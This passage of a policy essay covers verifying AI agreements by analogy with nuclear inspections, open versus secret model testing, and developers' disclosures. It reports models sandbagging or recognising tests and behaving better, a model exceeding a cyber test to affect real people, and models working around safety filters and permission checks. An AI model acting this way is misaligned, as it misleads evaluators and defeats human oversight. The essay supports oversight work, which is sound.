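The host fears that the box secretly stores or transmits the full measurement. The inspector fears that it shows green regardless of what is in the container. Either fear could be justified if the other side built the box or had unsupervised access to it for a night. The inspector also cannot take the box home afterwards to examine it, because the host will worry that traces of the measurement remain inside.

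Random choice helps an inspector detect altered equipment. Suppose the host supplies ten identical boxes, and the inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes the other nine apart. If the host has altered one box, there is a one-in-ten chance that the inspector uses it and is fooled; otherwise, it is among the nine taken apart. If the host has altered two or more, the inspector is certain to take at least one of them apart. This works only if the inspector can recognize an altered box, which is hard when the alteration is inside a microchip.

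Britain and Norway began working on the problem together in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help it acquire any, so the British scientists had to keep some information from their partners. The two teams designed a barrier simple enough for both to understand fully.

In a 2009 exercise in Norway, Britain and Norway swapped roles. Norwegians played the country dismantling a nuclear weapon, and the British played inspectors from a country without any. Radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. In 2010, Norwegian inspectors visited a British site to practice carrying out an inspection when there were things they were not allowed to see. The exercises showed that a country without nuclear weapons can help design the equipment and carry out an inspection. They could not show whether hostile states would trust the result, since Britain and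 Norway are allies.

### Zero-knowledge verification

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers invented such proofs for mathematical statements, and Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) applied the idea to physical objects in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*. Their method never records the secret measurement, so no computer has to hide or erase it.

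The inspector sends a beam of neutrons through the warhead to a set of detectors on the far side. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the counts form a kind of X-ray picture, which would normally be secret. To prevent this, the host preloads each detector with a hidden count, chosen so that the preload and the neutrons passing through a genuine warhead add up to the same total everywhere. An invented example with three detectors and a total of 5,000 shows how it works:

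| Detector | Hidden preload | Genuine warhead adds | Total | Fake adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,800 | 1,200 | 5,000 | 1,500 | 5,300 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| 3 | 2,900 | 2,100 | 5,000 | 2,100 | 5,000 |

The inspector sees only the totals. A genuine warhead gives 5,000 at every detector, which doesn't reveal its design. The fake lets too many neutrons through at detector 1, so the total there is above 5,000.

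Real counts vary by chance, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the total, here about 71. A genuine warhead would usually give a count between about 4,860 and 5,140. The fake's count of 5,300 is more than four standard deviations too high, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 measurements.

The host could try to cheat by preloading detector 1 with 3,500, so that the fake also reads 5,000. To stop this, the host must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at random which set goes on the suspect item and which on a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Half the time, the doctored set goes on the genuine warhead and reads 4,700, while the honest set goes on the fake and reads 5,300. If the two sides repeat the procedure five times with fresh detectors, a cheating host escapes detection about once in 32 attempts.

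The detectors need no electronics, so neither side has to worry about a hidden transmitter. They contain tiny droplets in a gel, and a droplet turns into a visible bubble when a neutron hits it.

The 2014 paper reported only computer simulations of the method. Two years later, Philippe and colleagues tried it in a laboratory at Princeton, using cubes of aluminum and steel in place of a warhead. Their equipment showed whether two arrangements of cubes matched without revealing the arrangements. The experiment involved no plutonium and no opponent trying to cheat. An inspector using the method would still need one warhead known to be genuine.

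### Checking a claim about a model

In a warhead inspection the host has the main secrets, but in an AI inspection the inspector may also have secrets to protect. Suppose the United States promises that model M is below an agreed limit on hacking ability, and China wants to check this by testing M on 40 unrepaired software flaws that it has kept secret. If the Americans see the test, they learn what the flaws are, and if the Chinese inspectors can copy M's weights, China gets the model.

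A sealed computer could act as an information barrier for both sides. The Americans would load M and the Chinese would load their test, both in encrypted form. The computer would decrypt them, run the test, report "over" or "under" and erase everything.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl and colleagues (2025) built a small version of this. They used a trusted execution environment, a protected area in a processor that is meant to hide data even from the computer's owner. The environment also signs a statement of which program it ran, so that someone elsewhere can check. Their prototype ran common benchmarks on Llama 3.1, an open model, while keeping the model and the questions confidential.

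The protection is weakest against someone with physical access to the computer. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, among others, published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory and extracted the secret keys, which let them forge the signed statements. A state could easily do this to a machine in its own building. Two governments would probably have to guard the computer jointly and take spare ones apart, as with the warhead boxes.

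Even if the sealed computer worked perfectly, a model could perform below its ability in a test, whereas a warhead gives off the same radiation whether or not anyone is measuring it. The developer might have trained the model to fail, or the model might detect the test and underperform. A result of "under" therefore means only that M did not show the ability on that occasion. Inspectors could retrain M inside the sealed computer to bring out hidden skills, but the Americans would have to let a foreign program alter and probe their model for days.

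The inspector must also know that the tested model is the one in use. Both sides could compute a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that changes if even one weight changes, and data centers could report the hash of each model they run. But developers update their models often, and the hash changes just as much after a harmless correction as after a major improvement. Negotiators would have to require a new test for every version or find another way to recognize the changes that matter.

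### Checking a claim about a data center

States could instead agree on how much computing power developers use to train models, or on where they run them. An inspector needs no secret knowledge of bombs or software flaws to check such rules. The EU's AI Act already uses a public figure of this kind, presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. An inspector could estimate the total from the number of chips, their speed and the time they ran. For example, 10,000 chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second would pass that figure in about 29 days:

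10⁴ × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds = 10²⁵

However, computing power is only a rough guide to danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it, so the limit would have to fall over time.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of checks on AI projects that use thousands of advanced chips. The first relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and the other three on people, for example through whistleblower programs. The layers are largely independent, so anyone who defeated one would still have to get past the others. When the report appeared, much of the equipment did not yet exist or had not been rigorously tested.

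To find hidden data centers, the same report suggests more familiar methods: satellite and infrared images, records from data center suppliers, and inspections of suspicious sites. It also suggests checking data centers against their design documents, as IAEA inspectors do with nuclear plants, to look for concealed rooms with undeclared chips.

Inspectors could check what a declared data center does by repeating a sample of its work. The operator would keep a sealed record of every job, and the inspectors would rerun a random selection on a trusted computer. If 1 percent of the jobs broke the rules, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95 percent of the time. The trusted computer could report only whether the results matched, so the inspectors would not need to see the model's weights.

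Running the same job twice seldom gives exactly the same result, because chips round numbers in slightly different ways. *DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) presents a method for distinguishing these rounding differences from real ones. From about 300 tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), the method could almost always detect that an operator had secretly substituted a compressed version of the model.

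Sampling does not help if the operator leaves forbidden jobs out of the record. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes checking everything a model is used for as difficult. One solution would be to fit every AI chip with a tamper-resistant unit that enforces the rules, but according to the report, this would probably be much harder than keeping the model's weights at a few closely watched sites. Even those sites would have to be secure against the developer's own staff.

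That report predicts that low-technology methods will be critical if states need an agreement soon, because physical access can often replace equipment that is not ready. It also recommends building AI data centers away from military bases and ordinary data centers, so that inspectors could enter without seeing unrelated secrets. Separating the sites would be much cheaper before construction than after.

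| Claim | What the inspector sees | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| A model is below a limit on dangerous ability | "Over" or "under" | A 2025 prototype for ordinary benchmarks, and a known attack on the type of hardware it uses |
| A data center did only the declared work | Whether a random sample of jobs gives the same results | A method for comparing results, but no proven way to catch unrecorded jobs |
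| There are no hidden data centers | Images, suppliers' records, the buildings | The methods, which inspectors have used in other fields |
| Chips will refuse forbidden work | A signed report from the chip or its enclosure | Mostly designs |

Inspectors could therefore start looking for hidden data centers sooner than they could verify a limit on dangerous abilities. Rules about the number and location of chips are also easier to defend in public, because legislators can understand a count of chips without a classified briefing.

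### Turning two secret thresholds into one

Suppose both governments nevertheless want to limit dangerous abilities, and each already has a secret threshold. Cryptographers have known since the 1980s how two people can find out who is richer without either revealing their wealth. The same technique could compare the two thresholds, but the result would mean little because the governments use different tests. Succeeding on 24 of the 40 flaws in the American test may be harder or easier than succeeding on 30 of the 50 in the Chinese test.

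The governments could compare verdicts on models that both can download. Each would run its own secret test on the same five open models and announce only whether each model was over its threshold. The result might look like this:

| Open model, weakest first | American verdict | Chinese verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Under | Under |
| B | Under | Under |
| C | Under | Over |
| D | Over | Over |
| E | Over | Over |

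They would disagree only about C. If they adopted the stricter view, the shared limit would be "less capable than C". Neither side would have revealed a test item or a score. Anyone else could download C, test it on flaws that manufacturers have already fixed, and express the limit as a public score.

A drawback of the method is that the verdicts show roughly where each secret threshold lies. It would also fail if the two tests ranked the models differently, for example because one concentrated on routers and the other on factory controllers. The governments would then need a separate limit for each skill. Either government could also announce false verdicts to get a limit that suited its own models. The other could not prove that they were false, but it could refuse the limit if its own test showed that C was too dangerous. The method cannot set a limit above the strongest open model.

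### The talks between the United States and China

China and the United States are not yet discussing anything so specific in public. Their May 2026 summit set up bodies to manage trade but left the hardest questions, including AI, "outside the room", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*.

In September, US and Chinese experts warned that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyberattack, leaving leaders minutes to decide whether the other government was responsible (AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026)). Their proposals included putting nuclear systems off limits, keeping serious cyberattacks under human control and setting up a hotline (The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear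 crisis*).

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but the two governments then announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. Their statements match closely except for the name of the technology. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses "artificial intelligence", while the White House statement uses "super intelligence".

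Neither government has explained publicly what counts as an incident, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The same article mentions an OpenAI model that entered nonpublic parts of an Australian health statistics service during internal training in June. If that service had been Chinese, officials in Beijing might have mistaken the intrusion for an attack. Washington could have told them it was an accident without revealing anything secret.

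An alert would be harder to write if a model had escaped and was using some of the 40 secret flaws. Chinese officials would need to know which routers to disconnect, and the NSA would not want to tell them. The two governments could decide in advance which parts of a finding an alert must include. A sensible minimum might be the fact of the incident, the kind of system at risk and a statement that nobody ordered the incident.

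*Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) discusses a possible model, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987. The centers are open around the clock and exchange notices of events such as missile launches. Treaties specify what those notices must contain, so staff do not have to decide during a crisis how much to reveal.

The dialogue might also cover testing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report. China's public summary did not mention this. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information. Testing methods would be a natural choice, since America's allies already exchange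 them through the network of AI institutes. However, Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Trump and Xi agreed on a rule for military AI when they met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent first said the rule was that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The second version would allow much that the first forbids, such as a drone choosing a single target by itself.

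Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the rule will work. The leaders could agree on it without comparing secrets because it sets no technical threshold. Compliance would be very hard to verify, because a satellite can photograph a missile but cannot show whether a person approved the launch, and neither military is likely to let the other read its command records. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

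## What open testing can establish without secret knowledge

Governments hold nearly all the expert knowledge about warheads, so inspectors have to work around state secrets. In AI, by contrast, companies build and own the leading models, and many of the people who know how to test them work for those companies, universities or independent groups. The NSA has to ask a developer for early access to a model, which the Atomic Energy Commission never had to do for nuclear weapons.

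Some experts therefore think civilian bodies can manage without most classified findings. *Declaration of Justin Hendrix* (2026) summarizes an argument by Jake Taylor, whom it credits with establishing CAISI. Taylor wants the federal government to provide public, standardized tests. He believes the benefit of tests that people trust outweighs the risk of adversaries learning from them.

Britain has become somewhat more open about its test results. For its first two years, the AI Security Institute (AISI) shared them mainly with officials and AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. In December 2025 it published the trends from its tests of more than 30 models.

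How far this argument holds depends on the risk:

| Risk | What open testers can measure | What a secret test could add |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control and deception | Whether a model disobeys, hides what it is doing or gets around safeguards | Its behavior on real classified work |
| AI speeding up AI research | How fast models improve, and how much staff rely on them | Very little |
| Hacking | Attacks on repaired flaws and simulated networks | Attacks on unrepaired flaws and real government defenses |
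| Biological and chemical weapons | Knowledge, planning, laboratory work with harmless substitutes | Whether a plan for a real weapon would work |
| Nuclear weapons | Public physics, and whether the model refuses to answer | Whether its answers are right |

### Loss of control and deception

Testers can notice that a model has disobeyed without knowing any state secrets. AISI saw a clear case when it tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Internet access was on, as was normal in AISI's cyber tests at the time, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

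With 43 runs, the true rate on this test could be from about 11 to 35 percent. The rate is probably far lower in everyday use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the company monitored its own staff's use of the next version, Mythos 5.1, and found the model working around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01 percent of the monitored responses. A system card is the report a developer publishes about a new model.

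AISI published its account of the incident in August 2026. Eight months earlier, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* had reported that no model in AISI's tests showed harmful or spontaneous behavior. Because both statements were public, a regulator who had relied on the earlier one could see that it was out of date.

Deception is harder to measure because a model may behave well only when it recognizes a test. Anthropic looks for this by having an investigator examine the model's internal activity during simulated conversations. A second system scores each conversation from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 percent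 of conversations, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1.

The post criticizes Anthropic for not estimating how much the model's awareness of being tested changed its behavior, or in which direction. If a model becomes more careful when it suspects a test, the published results make it look safer than it is.

Classifying a test wouldn't stop a model from recognizing it. Keeping the questions out of the model's training data would help, but a university can do that by not sharing them. An intelligence agency's main advantage is that it can watch a model do real secret work, which outsiders would struggle to imitate convincingly.

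### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI models make AI research much faster, new abilities could appear before anyone has tested for them. METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, spent 11 weeks studying whether this was happening at Anthropic. Its staff examined performance data on released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

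METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI.

Anthropic's own warning threshold is a sustained doubling caused by AI. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have made research about 1.8 times as fast, just under the threshold. At the top of METR's range, it would be well over:

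1 + 0.8 × (2.9 − 1) ≈ 2.5

The published numbers are therefore not enough to determine whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models as of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disputes Anthropic's later decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it.

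Anthropic has better evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company let METR share its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. A Top Secret clearance would not give a regulator a better claim to that evidence.

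### Hacking

AISI measures hacking ability partly by the length of the tasks a model can complete alone, judged by how long they would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The first rate multiplies the length by nearly 3 in a year, and the second by nearly 6:

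2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 and 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9

Two later models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend. It also described the set of tasks as narrow, so the doubling time may not apply to other kinds of hacking.

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models in 2023 could do tasks suited to an apprentice with less than a year of experience. In 2025 they began completing tasks that usually require an expert with more than ten years of experience.

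Legislators could use these results to decide how often a law should require new tests. If abilities double every five months, they would double more than twice between annual tests. Legislators can work this out without knowing about any unrepaired flaw.

Secret tests are more useful than open ones for protecting a particular system. For example, an agency can run a model against a copy of a real military network, including the alarms meant to detect intruders.

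### Biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 shows how much a company can publish about its biology tests. It contains four of the five parts of a finding: the fact that a test was run, the verdict, the thresholds, and the scores with their methods. It describes the fifth part, the test items, only in general terms.

| Test of Mythos 5.1 | Level Anthropic set as notable | Result |
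|---|---|---|
| Planning how to obtain a virus, two tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that passes suppliers' security checks and would still work | All 10 viruses | 1 of 10 |

Anthropic doubts that the last test is a good guide to whether the DNA would work in a laboratory, and plans to drop it.

Specialists in biological and chemical defense also tried to plan attacks with the model's help and rated its usefulness from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which meant that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Anthropic concluded that the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

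The thresholds for those verdicts are public but loosely worded. In a similar exercise with Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.2 but wants to know what number would have changed it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in a real laboratory with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best AI models of mid-2025, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Participants had eight weeks to complete tasks similar to those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers chose a virus used in gene therapy so that nobody had to make anything dangerous.

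| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The people with AI did no better overall, though they seemed to get further through the steps. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

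So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks. The models are also more than a year old. The trial is better evidence about the gap between written tests and laboratory work than about the danger from Mythos 5.2.

The results were very different for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI had up to 13 hours for some tasks and outscored the experts on several benchmarks. The models often did better alone than novices did using them, which suggests that the novices were getting less out of the models than they could.

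A government laboratory with classified knowledge of past weapons programs could judge whether a model's plan would work and which steps most people fail at. Companies can get some of that expertise by hiring former officials, but those advisers can't reveal the classified information they learned.

### Nuclear weapons

Open testing is weakest for nuclear weapons. Outsiders can check whether a model understands published physics, whether it refuses to discuss bomb design, and how long a determined user needs to overcome the refusal. They can't check whether its answer about an unpublished step is correct, and a retired weapons designer who knows may not be allowed to say.

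Developers have the same difficulty. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, but its table of contents lists no nuclear test. The company relies on the NNSA for such tests.

Testing models on published physics might still serve as an early warning. A model that makes basic mistakes about reactors is unlikely to design a working bomb. Correct answers would leave open whether a model could design one, so the regulator would have to ask the NNSA for at least a verdict.

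### Checking an open test against a secret one

For hacking and biology, a regulator could use an open test as a stand-in for a secret one, but this is useful only if the two give similar results. An open test could overstate a model's ability. In Hong and colleagues' trial, models helped less in a laboratory than their excellent benchmark scores had suggested. An open test could also understate a model's ability, for example if an ordinary grader marked an answer wrong that a specialist would recognize as correct.

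An agency that had run both kinds of test could check this without releasing its secret scores. Suppose the NSA and a university each rank the same six models by hacking ability. The two rankings match except that the second and third models swap places, as do the fifth and sixth. Four models have therefore moved by one place each. A standard measure called the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, would be:

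1 − (6 × 4) / (6 × 35) ≈ 0.89

The NSA could publish that number without revealing a flaw, a score or its threshold. A figure of 0.89 would give a regulator some reason to trust the university's test, though six models are too few to be sure, while 0.2 would be a reason to stop using the test.

The two tests could rank the models in the same order but give different estimates of how dangerous the models are. The best model might succeed on 30 percent of the university's flaws and 80 percent of the NSA's. The agency should therefore also say whether the open test tends to make models look safer or more dangerous than the secret one does.

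### What regulators can demand without a clearance

Several laws already oblige developers to hand over evidence about their models.

| Law | Main duties of the largest developers |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a summary of the risk assessment for each new frontier model; report serious incidents to the state within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
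| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |
| The EU's AI Act and its code of practice | Give the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each of the most capable models |

The New York deadlines come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the audit date comes from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Companies can sign the EU's code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Anthropic has written one compliance framework for both the California law and the EU code.

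California also requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. This matters because a company may use a model for months before releasing it. The public can't obtain these summaries or the incident reports under the state's public records law, but the office may pass incident reports to the legislature. A state senator such as Josh Becker could therefore learn about a company's accident while knowing nothing about the federal framework.

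However, the definition of a serious incident is narrow. In California, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The AISI incident would probably not have qualified, although it affected real people and organizations. The public learned of it because AISI chose to publish.

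All these laws allow some secrecy. Under SB 53, developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. New York allows similar redactions. Under the EU's code, companies should give the AI Office an unredacted report on each model, except where national security law forbids it.

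That exception would matter if the NSA told a developer its model's secret score. The developer would have to leave the score out of its reports to California and the AI Office. The AI Office is also unlikely to get the score from the US government. But the developer could still report its own tests of the same model, because the government does not own them.

### Evidence that companies hold back

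Anthropic itself ran most of the tests in its system card, and it decides which outsiders see a model early. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) notes that Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model that AISI did not get to test before release. By November, CAISI had also stopped publishing reports on particular models, so the public now depends even more on what companies choose to show.

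A company can leave a misleading impression without publishing anything false. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, gave a best estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. Using figures from that version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Readers of the public version could not have known how close the company was to its threshold.

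Companies sometimes publish embarrassing facts. The same risk report disclosed that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons had been off during 133 million exchanges with contractors, and it revised an earlier verdict (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). An outsider could hardly have discovered this by testing the public product.

Independent reviewers can help if they are allowed to publish their disagreements. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey. Anthropic could veto publication of another review, in October, or redact any part of it, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company made no redactions and that they did not change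 their conclusions. However, a company that disliked a review could use those powers. Legally required auditors, as in Illinois, would be in a stronger position if the company could not veto their conclusions.

### Whether open tests help attackers

Taylor's case for public tests is strongest where the test contains little that an attacker could use. A test of whether a model obeys instructions is usually harmless to publish, but a set of working attacks on unpatched routers is not. Biology tests fall between the two, because even a study that uses a harmless virus can reveal which steps beginners find hardest.

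Hong and colleagues asked a board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security to assess the risks of publishing their study, and the board then authorized its release. Two of the study's funders each had a representative on the board, so it was not fully independent. But its members could weigh the danger of each detail without classifying the whole study, and other scientists can examine the method.

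Published test questions can end up in a model's training data, so a regulator could publish the method and a few sample questions, keep the rest private and replace them regularly. Outside experts could inspect the private questions under a confidentiality agreement, which takes much less time to arrange than a security clearance.
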